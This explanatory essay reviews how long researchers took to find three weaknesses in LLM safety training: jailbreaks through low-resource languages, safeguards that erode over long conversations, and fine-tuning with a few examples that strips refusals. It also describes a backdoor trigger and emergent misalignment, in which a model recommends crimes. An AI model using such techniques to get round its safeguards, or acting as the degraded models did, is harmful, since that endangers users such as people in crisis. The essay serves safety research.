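The failure was easy to find. Deng and colleagues began with a pilot study of ChatGPT in 30 languages. They used Google Translate on 15 harmful requests from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, and anyone could have run the same test on the day the report came out. Across the resulting 450 requests, the average rate of unsafe replies was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones.

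Yong and colleagues suggest one reason nobody checked: researchers had underestimated how well language models could understand and write low-resource languages. Earlier studies had found that models performed worse in these languages. Someone who assumes that a model can barely write Zulu has little reason to check whether it will write something dangerous in Zulu. The assumption was reasonable for older models, but GPT-4's results on OpenAI's translated exam were evidence against it. Most safety researchers also worked in English.

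Three studies appeared in one month after a long period with none, which suggests a common trigger. Wei and colleagues had published their account of mismatched generalization in July 2023, along with a scheme for labeling replies. Yong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both adopted the scheme. The three studies came only three months after that account, so a shared method and a clear hypothesis may have sped up the discovery more than any change in the models did.

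### Why comprehension carries over further than refusal

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, found that translating safety examples into other languages helped surprisingly little. Translation was the obvious remedy because models pick up a language from ordinary text but learn to refuse mainly from safety examples.

They first confirmed the gap in GPT-4. Among replies that addressed the request, 0% to 2% were harmful in nine high-resource languages, compared with 25% to 38% in nine low-resource ones. They then took the base version of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and gave it safety training with data translated into five high-resource and five low-resource languages in equal amounts. The table shows the share of harmful replies, again leaving out irrelevant ones:

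| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| Trained to imitate safe answers in all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

Before safety training, there was hardly any gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. Roughly four in five of the base model's relevant replies were harmful in both groups, although it gave relevant replies to only about a third of the requests in high-resource languages and a quarter in low-resource ones. The gap appeared because the training worked much better in some languages than in others, so the most effective training, Meta's, also produced the widest gap. A developer who looked only at English would have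 seen the most improvement just as the other languages fell behind.

The reinforcement learning step shows one way this happens. It relies on a second model that scores replies. Shen and colleagues found that this model scored the better of two replies higher 63% of the time in high-resource languages and 49% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. In low-resource languages such as Hausa and Igbo, the training was therefore rewarding replies more or less at random.

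Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to pretraining, which they say includes too little text in these languages for later training to build on. The coin-toss result fits this explanation, but their direct test of it is weak. They repeated the training on a version of Llama 2 that had received extra multilingual pretraining, and harmful replies fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap did not narrow. Poor translations may also have contributed, because a fairly small translation model produced all the training data.

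More recent work suggests that translated safety training does help once a model knows the language reasonably well. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) took copies of Llama 3.1 from which others had removed the refusal behavior and trained them to refuse again. When they trained the 70B model only in English, it still complied with an average of 9.1% of harmful requests in six less-resourced European languages, and with 19.8% in Slovenian. When they trained it in all twelve of the study's languages, those figures were 0.8% and 1.5%. The twelve-language training used twelve times as many examples, but this does not fully explain the improvement, since training on six large languages with six times as many examples as the English set left the average at 5.2%. The smaller 8B model gained nothing from the extra languages.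 Slovenian is also a much easier case than Igbo because it has a large supply of digital text.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the same pattern inside the models. When a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers averaged these points for harmful English requests and for harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as the English "refusal direction", *r*(en). They did the same in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and calculated how much of the English direction reappeared:

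> retained share = *r*(en) · *r*(other language) / *r*(en) · *r*(en)

A share of 100% would mean that the model separated harmful from harmless requests along the English direction as strongly in another language as in English. The share was below 10% in eleven of the twelve model-language combinations in the main results, and negative in six of those eleven. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

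This evidence for the mechanism is suggestive but limited. The models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters), and a low share could just as easily mean that a model barely understands Twi as that it understands a request but fails to connect it with refusal. Oppong and colleagues also did not measure the models' behavior, and the share does not translate directly into it.

### How long the repair has taken

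BGR's *ChatGPT 'Hack' That Used Uncommon Languages To Get Banned Info* soon reported that the problem seemed to be fixed, because the reporter's attempts to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result had failed. The Register, another news site, tried the same request and got a partly nonsensical answer. Neither outcome is strong evidence of whether the problem was fixed. In the original study, GPT-4 answered fewer than half of the requests in Scots Gaelic, so a single request would fail more often than not even without a fix.

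Better evidence came two years later. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages on the same 520 AdvBench requests. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, gave unsafe replies to fewer than 1% of them in every language. Its rate in Bengali was 0.8%, compared with 13.3% for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 2% in every language. GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, so OpenAI may have fixed the problem for plainly worded requests as little as seven months after the October papers, though this measurement didn't appear until 25 months after them. AdvBench had been public since 2023, so these results may overstate the newer models' safety. On a second benchmark, GPT-4o's rates were higher, at 4% in English and 8% in Bengali.

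The improvement was much less complete elsewhere. Small open models still gave unsafe replies to about half of the AdvBench requests in their worst languages (52% in Bengali for Llama 3.1 8B and 51% in Telugu for Qwen2.5 7B). When Atil and colleagues used wording designed to defeat safety training, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe replies was 11% in English and 93% in Bengali, so its language gap had closed only for plain requests. Under the same attack, Qwen2.5 7B was instead less safe in English (99%) than in Telugu (67%), perhaps because it understood the attack better in English.

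These ten languages include none of the four low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues tested. For Zulu, the best later comparison is by Marx and Dunaiski. Their worst result for single messages was 17.4%, about a third of the 2023 figure for GPT-4.

Researchers are still finding out whether safety training fails in many African languages, and models' poor comprehension of these languages makes the results hard to interpret. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), an untuned model refused all 500 harmful requests in Hausa, but a judge model rated 96% of the refusals as low quality, and the untuned model was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless requests. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) documents the same comprehension problem in Yoruba, but also a real safety failure, with an attack success rate for GPT-4o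 Mini that was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. Where a model cannot yet follow Hausa, the discovery lag has not started. It will start unannounced when a later version can, and an old test result showing 100% refusals could easily discourage people from testing again.

Translated benchmarks can also miss failures in languages that a model does understand. *TukaBench* (2026), a test set for African languages, exposed more failures with requests rewritten to fit local culture than with direct translations from English.

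Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies, chosen from about 1,500, and concluded that the gap persists. They list many ways to repair it. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes a more recent method, training aimed at the parts of a model that carry safety behavior between languages. This turned harmful answers in Swahili and Korean into refusals without making the model refuse harmless requests excessively. Developers do not appear to use such methods widely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote in its July brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages" and, where it does, covers only a handful of high-resource ones.

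That is hard to reconcile with the low rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, unless stronger models apply more of their English training to other languages or separate filters catch what the models miss. The Forum says it is unclear whether the remaining failures come from the models, the filters or both, and recommends testing the two separately. The source of the failures affects how long a fix lasts, because a developer who publishes a model's weights can't make users keep the filter.

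Even confirming that a fix worked is difficult without people who speak the language. The Forum cites an exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which government bodies from several countries tested safeguards with more than 6,000 translated requests in ten languages. Automated evaluations differed substantially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all Japanese and Telugu.

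## How long did it take to find that safeguards weaken in long conversations?

The first warning came sooner than it did for language, but the delay was longer. Microsoft reported problems in long sessions in February 2023, within ten days of announcing its Bing chatbot. By April 2024, 17 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers had published tests of attacks carried out over several messages. In August 2025, 33 months after the release, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safety training could weaken during a long conversation with an ordinary user.

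### Bing's first ten days

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft unveiled a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Users soon posted exchanges in which the chatbot seemed angry or afraid, and Prakash (2023) reported that it could turn testy if people talked to it for long enough. According to GeekWire, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that his conversation with it had unsettled him so much that he could not sleep.

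Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the chatbot's first week, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its intended tone. Microsoft thought that very long sessions might confuse the model. Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* reports that Microsoft limited each session to five turns on February 17.

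The cap avoided the problem by ending sessions after five turns, so they never reached fifteen. Most users lost little, since Microsoft wrote that the vast majority found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. But gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* reported that Microsoft soon began to loosen the limit, first to six turns and then to eight. A cap also suits a search engine much better than a chatbot that people use for advice or company.

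Microsoft suspected the problem in February 2023 but did not report how often it occurred. Bing's outbursts were also a different fault from answering a harmful request, and other developers could reasonably have thought they were specific to Bing. Still, Microsoft had identified long conversations as the condition to test and said roughly at what length the trouble began. The test format also existed, since Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had published a large red-teaming study in 2022 in which people attacked models through dialogues. Five months after Bing's launch, Wei and colleagues still listed multi-turn jailbreaks as an open question.

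### Four defenses, retested by people

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft reported that safety training could fail when a harmful purpose emerged over several messages, and researchers at Anthropic reported that it could fail when the input was very long. (For very long inputs, the discovery lag starts later than ChatGPT's release, when developers first offered models that could accept them.)

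By then, other researchers had built defenses meant to withstand jailbreaks in general. In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues retested four of them, all built on Llama 3 8B, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They used 240 harmful behaviors from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. For each behavior, up to three experienced red teamers had up to 30 minutes each to get a harmful answer in conversation. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged the answer harmful.

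| Defense | How it works | Six automated single-turn attacks combined | People in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Alters the model's internal activity when it moves toward harmful content | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | Trains the model while disturbing its internal activity | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | Trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | Commercial model that cuts off harmful content | 0.0% | 70.4% |

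The automated column counts a behavior as a success if any of the six attacks worked, so it overstates how well any single attack did. None succeeded on more than 6% of behaviors against RR or LAT. DeRTa is the exception, because single-turn attacks had already succeeded against it on two thirds of the behaviors. The zero for Cygnet comes from its developers' paper. Li and colleagues could not run the automated attacks on Cygnet, and they warn against comparing its two figures directly.

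The gap between the columns is large, but conversation accounts for only part of it. The red teamers could also vary how random the model's output was, and they adapted to each defense as they went. About 92% of their successes on HarmBench took more than one turn. That suggests the extra turns helped, but Li and colleagues did not test how often the same people would succeed by skill alone, with a single message each.

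### When nobody is attacking

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2025). He had exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts over several months, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), an article on how to test chatbots for mental health risks.

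OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day, said that the company's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", but did not say when it had first noticed, how often it happened, or after how many messages.

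The statement came exactly 1,000 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. OpenAI says its training on self-harm dates from early 2023, so the delay for this safeguard was about two and a half years.

Earlier that month, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) had compared its new open models with GPT-4o, the model at the center of the lawsuit. GPT-4o gave acceptable replies to 100% of the self-harm items in OpenAI's standard test, but to 73.5% of requests for self-harm instructions in a newer test made of "highly multi-turn" conversations that resemble real use. OpenAI had also made the newer test harder in other ways, so length may explain only part of the drop. GPT-4o had been on the market for 15 months when the model card came out.

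In their complaint, quoted by Tech Policy Press, Raine's parents allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with one-off prompts. They base this claim on a later OpenAI safety document. They also allege that OpenAI moved up the launch to compete with Google, leaving no time for proper safety testing (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

OpenAI first released figures on how safety changed with conversation length in October 2025. Morrin describes a graph from a 40-turn test in which the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more consistent.

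| Date | What became public | Months since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Microsoft describes trouble in long Bing sessions, without a rate | 3 |
| April 2024 | Microsoft and Anthropic report tests of deliberate attacks | 17 |
| August 2024 | Li and colleagues report success rates against four defenses | 21 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI acknowledges the weakening and publishes a multi-turn score for GPT-4o | 33 |
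| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes results by length of conversation | 35 |

The discovery lag is therefore at most 17 months for deliberate attacks, and nearly twice as long for people in distress who are not trying to defeat the safeguards. Work on jailbreaks had shown that models could be led over a conversation to comply with requests they had refused. But jailbreak studies assume an adversary, so it is easy to treat their results as only a security matter. Someone still had to ask whether safeguards would also weaken when a person simply kept talking.

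### Whether replies get worse or only more numerous

A long conversation is riskier than a short one even if the model never changes. If each reply had a 1% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation of 50 would be

> 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Li and colleagues counted whole conversations, so their figures cannot distinguish this accumulation from a real decline in the safeguards. Telling the two apart requires the failure rate at each turn of the conversation.

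In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured how often three open models replied safely as conversations grew longer. They gave each model two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about weapons, and had a second copy of the model play a user who kept pressing. A separate classifier judged every reply. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of 51st replies. Safety therefore did decline, and it kept declining far beyond the point where most tests stop.

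One of the three, GPT-OSS 20B, had complied with only 0.4% of translated requests in the test by Neuwinger and colleagues. In long conversations, however, its share of safe replies fell from 90% to 28% on the medical request and from 100% to 38% on the other.

The model's replies kept getting worse even though the simulated user did not become more aggressive, and the classifier rated a growing share of the user's messages as safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's own earlier replies cause the decline. Each reply continues the whole conversation, so a partial concession becomes part of the text that the next reply has to fit. The evidence for this is indirect, because a mild follow-up question can still pursue a harmful aim. The study also used only two requests and one automatic judge, so the exact percentages could change considerably.

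Anthropic published a more direct test of this kind of momentum in December 2025. It gave newer models real conversations about mental health struggles that older models had sometimes handled badly, and had them continue from the middle as if they had written the earlier replies. The last column of the table shows how often the newer models recovered.

| Model | Appropriate replies to single messages with clear risk | Appropriate handling of multi-turn scenarios | Appropriate continuation of older conversations |
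|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The single-message scores differ by 1.5 points, and the scores in the other two columns differ by 30 and 55. Someone who saw only the first column would have had almost no basis for choosing between these models. Part of the difference between columns comes from stricter marking, because the multi-turn test also penalized needless refusals and overbearing advice.

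The cleanest test of length changes only where a message appears. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, at points up to 200 turns into transcripts, mostly from psychotherapy. They asked 49 models and eight clinicians to classify the statements and scored the answers with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. F1 fell in every model family as statements appeared later, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and at turn 200. Eight of the nine proprietary models still outscored the clinicians at turn 200.

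The decline depended on the content of the earlier conversation as well as its length, and was steepest after adversarial material. Restating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the loss in the therapy transcripts but only 38% in the adversarial ones. This looks more like the instructions losing their effect than the model losing its ability to detect distress. Kalinich and colleagues measured only detection, though, and a model may detect distress and still reply badly.

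Safeguards can also weaken in short conversations. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, the rate at which chatbots overstepped limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. In both tests, as in the longer ones, the user replies to the model's answers.

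### Why single replies looked safe

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found differences between chatbots that a single-turn test would have missed. In 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The first reply suggested help in 99.7% of the conversations, so the chatbots would have scored nearly the same on that reply alone. But Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped suggesting outside help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten.

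The Claude models kept asking about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever asked once the user had changed the subject. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be, and a more persistent one is not necessarily safer. A developer could defend or criticize either pattern, but only after testing beyond the first reply.

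Developers had built training, tests and filters around single turns. Li and colleagues note that training to refuse often uses short, single-turn conversations. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that all the companies it covers have at least filters that react to words or phrases in a single turn. As with language, the tests left out the same conditions as the training. In its documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it would replace its standard test because recent models scored close to perfect on it and the results no longer gave a useful signal.

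Another reason is that testing conversations takes more time and money than testing single messages. Anyone can send a benchmark of single messages to any model, but a conversation cannot be written out in advance in the same way, because the user's second message depends on the model's first reply. A person or another model has to play the user, and someone has to judge the result in context. At up to 30 minutes an attempt, one pass through Li and colleagues' 240 behaviors could take 120 hours for each defense. They estimate that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, and suggest this may be why most developers of defenses had used only automated attacks.

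Simulated users have made conversations much easier to produce, but nobody can test every possible conversation. Salmani and Lewis let both sides choose between two candidate messages at every step, which gave 2,048 paths after 11 steps. After 101 steps there would be about 2.5 × 10³⁰, so they had to sample the longer conversations.

Testers therefore choose a conversation length, usually a short one. Morrin writes that newer multi-turn tests tend to use five turns, whereas harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Microsoft also capped Bing sessions at five turns, to keep them well short of the 15 questions at which it had seen trouble. Random samples of real use do not help much either. If 1% of chats have 50 or more messages, as Microsoft found, a reviewer who reads 1,000 chats will see about ten that long.

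Even someone who reads the right conversation may find no single message to object to. An ordinary request can mean something else after signs of distress. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations with users in mental health crises. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), it found most models too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Agents on long autonomous tasks pose a similar problem. Morrin adds that a person can deteriorate by losing sleep or withdrawing from other people without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe, and no transcript grader would catch that.

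### What the repairs achieved

OpenAI's first published fix was the October 2025 version of GPT-5. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports over 95% reliability on a new set of long conversations that OpenAI chose because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

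OpenAI also ran new tests on the version it had been offering since August. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this version scored 27.3% on conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, while its replacement scored 92.6%. OpenAI built the test from cases that its models had handled badly, so the low score is weak evidence of how the August version performed in ordinary use. The test did not exist when that version launched, although the problem could have been measured then.

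OpenAI introduced a broader fix on May 14, 2026, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. It added safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time, including in a later conversation. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use such context better. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains on the default model at the time were 39% and 52%, respectively.

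OpenAI gave no starting rates for these gains, and it is unclear whether they were relative or in percentage points. A relative gain of 50% could be a rise from 30% to 45%, which leaves more than half of the cases failing, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves a tenth. Because no rate can exceed 100%, at most 67% of the responses were safe before the update if the gain was relative, and at most 50% if it was in percentage points. At least a third of the test cases on suicide and self-harm had therefore been failing.

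The 50% improvement is hard to reconcile with the figure of over 95% from seven months earlier, which leaves no room for a gain that large. The most likely explanation is that the tests differ. The October test used requests for instructions, whereas the May test covered cases in which the risk became clear only gradually. OpenAI did not publish the number or length of the conversations in the May test, so outsiders cannot check this. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries did not work by making ChatGPT cautious about everything.

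Testing has also become more routine. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added evaluations in which a simulated user holds a long conversation about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. It reported results from them again for GPT-5.4.

Independent results on newer models are mixed. Transluce found them far less likely than earlier models to encourage suicide explicitly or to reinforce delusions. But Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of consecutive chatbot versions from several companies, and in every pair the newer version stopped suggesting outside help earlier in the conversation.

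## How long did it take to find that further training undoes safety?

Researchers discovered this failure faster than the others. In the summer of 2023, Meta and OpenAI let outsiders fine-tune safety-trained models, and by October researchers had shown that fine-tuning on ten examples could remove most refusals. It took 6 to 18 months for researchers to find that training a model on one narrow bad habit can also make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, and they were studying something else when they found it.

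### Two openings in the summer of 2023

On July 18, 2023, Meta released Llama 2, including the weights of chat versions that it had trained to refuse harmful requests. Meta (2023) argued that open release was safer because outside developers and researchers could test the models and solve problems fast. On August 22, OpenAI opened a fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks*, 2023). Customers uploaded examples, and OpenAI ran the training and kept the weights. OpenAI had previously offered fine-tuning for base versions of GPT-3, but those models had no safety training that fine-tuning could undo.

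As with language, OpenAI foresaw part of the problem. At the launch, it said that it screened customers' training data with its moderation tool and GPT-4 to preserve the model's safety features. Such screening helps only if the damage comes from examples that look unsafe.

The first measurements appeared in October 2023, six to ten weeks after OpenAI's launch and 11 to 15 weeks after Meta's. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested both companies' models. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish cut the refusal rate of the largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1% with one graphics processor and less than $200. They argued that developers should test for this before releasing weights. In November, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) extended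 the result to GPT-4.

The delay was short because access to fine-tuning became available on a known date and the test was easy to run. Researchers could send a model a set of harmful requests in English, fine-tune it, send the same requests again and compare the responses. They didn't need translators or people to hold conversations with the model. They also had a reason to expect trouble, since neural networks often lose earlier skills when trained on something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

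The developers could have run the test sooner. OpenAI could retrain its own chat models before any customer could, and it held a private trial of its retraining service before the launch. OpenAI's delay was up to 11 months, counted from ChatGPT's release.

### What a few examples did

Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the rates below count only replies that scored 5. The researchers tested training data at three levels of risk: openly harmful data, data that broke no rule on its face, and ordinary data that a well-meaning customer might use.

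| Further training | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama 2 7B Chat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Harmless public data (Alpaca) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Harmless public data (Dolly) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

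(The starting rates differ because the researchers used different standing instructions with each set of data.)

Training on ten examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. For Llama 2, it took five weight updates. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had generalized from ten cases to harmful requests of every kind. Safety training had needed thousands of examples or more and had generalized less well.

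OpenAI's screen did not stop any of this. It let through all 100 of the openly harmful examples, although GPT-4, used as a judge, gave every one the highest harm score. A stricter screen could therefore have caught those examples, but not the ten in the third row, which the GPT-4 judge also passed. There would also have been no reason to reject Alpaca or Dolly.

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety less than fine-tuning on harmful data, but it probably matters more for how long a failure stays hidden. An attacker who removes a model's refusals knows they are gone, but a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students (Qi and colleagues' example) may assume that the original safety training still holds and never check. Safety was consistently weaker in categories such as malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a short test on other subjects could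 have missed most of the damage.

Testing each model after fine-tuning catches accidental losses of safety but not necessarily deliberate ones. Qi and colleagues produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of plain test requests, and to 63.3% of the same requests with a hidden trigger added. They told OpenAI about their results before publication.

### Why ordinary training does not protect refusals

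Fine-tuning looks for a change in the weights, Δθ, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

> − Σᵢ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the weights of the safety-trained model. Each example *i* consists of standing instructions *s*ᵢ, a user's message *u*ᵢ and the desired answer *a*ᵢ, and *p* is the probability that the changed model gives that answer. The penalty for an example is zero when the model is certain to give the desired answer, and grows as that answer becomes less likely. For instance, raising the probability from 1% to 50% cuts the penalty from 4.6 to 0.7.

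The sum runs only over the customer's examples. If none of them pairs a harmful request with a refusal, the sum does not penalize a change that destroys every refusal. The formula also has no term that penalizes moving far from θ. Refusals therefore survive only to the extent that training happens not to disturb them. Qi and colleagues found that larger updates and smaller batches of examples generally weakened refusals more.

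The obvious remedy is to add refusals to the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to the 100 openly harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. With the Alpaca dataset, 250 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 did no better (22.1%). The rate did not return to its level before fine-tuning in any of these cases.

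### The first few words of a reply

In June 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) published the best-known explanation of why so few updates are enough to undo safety training, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins and barely changes the model's tendencies later in the reply.

Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. When replies from base models were also made to start with a refusal, the share of harmful replies from Llama 2's base model fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Google's Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. In ordinary text, a refusal is seldom followed by compliance, so a base model that has started to refuse tends to continue refusing. Safety training can therefore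 get most of its effect by teaching a model to begin with a refusal.

The researchers then compared the safety-trained models with their base versions at each position *k* of a harmful answer:

> *D*(*k*) = Σ *p*(*w*) × log [*p*(*w*) / *b*(*w*)]

The sum is over every possible next token *w*. *p* and *b* are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model give *w*, based on the request and the answer so far. *D* is zero where the two models agree. It was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. The safety-trained Llama 2 therefore continued a harmful answer 42% of the time when five tokens of it were already in place, and 57% of the time when 40 were.

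This would explain why the damage happens so quickly. In a rerun of the earlier experiment with 100 harmful examples, Llama 2's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The largest changes were in the opening tokens.

The most persuasive evidence comes from an experiment in which Qi and colleagues changed the training formula to penalize changes to the first five tokens strongly and changes to later ones only weakly. After training on the harmful examples, Llama 2's rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary formula. After training on a harmless summarizing task, the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model learned the task almost as well. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could impose this formula on its customers, but Meta could not impose it on people who have downloaded Llama.

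The two usual methods of safety training do not train the later part of a reply. People who write example answers for the model do not write ones that start with harmful content and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the replies that the model itself produces, and once those all begin with a refusal, the training has nothing further to correct. Standard tests also cover only replies that begin with a refusal, so the model looks safe until something changes its opening words.

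Later work qualifies this account. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm inside a model get stronger as a harmful answer continues, but are clear only at the special markers that open the assistant's turn. So the model may still register harm long after it has stopped acting on those signs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, between positions 20 and 100, training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did, so the shallowness comes from how developers train models and is not inevitable.

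The account is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues' tailored refusals outlasted stock phrases, as the account would predict, but harmless fine-tuning still undid most of the protection. Harmless data does not always do damage, either. Gemma's rate rose from 1.8% to at most 2.9% after ordinary training on three harmless tasks. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations: that safety depends on a small share of the weights, that models return toward their pretraining, and that the outcome depends on how similar the new data is to the safety data.

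Researchers were slow to test for the failure outside text models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, by its own account the first systematic study of the problem in models that take sound as input, appeared in April 2026, 30 months after the first results for text. Training on harmless recordings raised the rate at which models complied with unsafe requests from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers had filtered the recordings before training, so the effect would probably be smaller for an ordinary customer training a model on their own recordings.

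### A failure that nobody was looking for

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, reported that GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on code with security flaws. They named the effect "emergent misalignment". Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they discovered it.

The group was studying whether models can describe their own behavior. It had trained a model to make risky choices, and the model then described itself as "bold", though the training data never mentioned risk. The researchers next trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code that did not mark the code as faulty. When asked to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, this model answered 15. It rated its own alignment at 40, which made the researchers suspicious. Betley mentioned this to his wife, the computer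 scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested making a plainly dangerous request, but the model refused. It recommended crimes and proposed enslaving people only when they turned to innocent questions, such as what to do about boredom or what it wished for.

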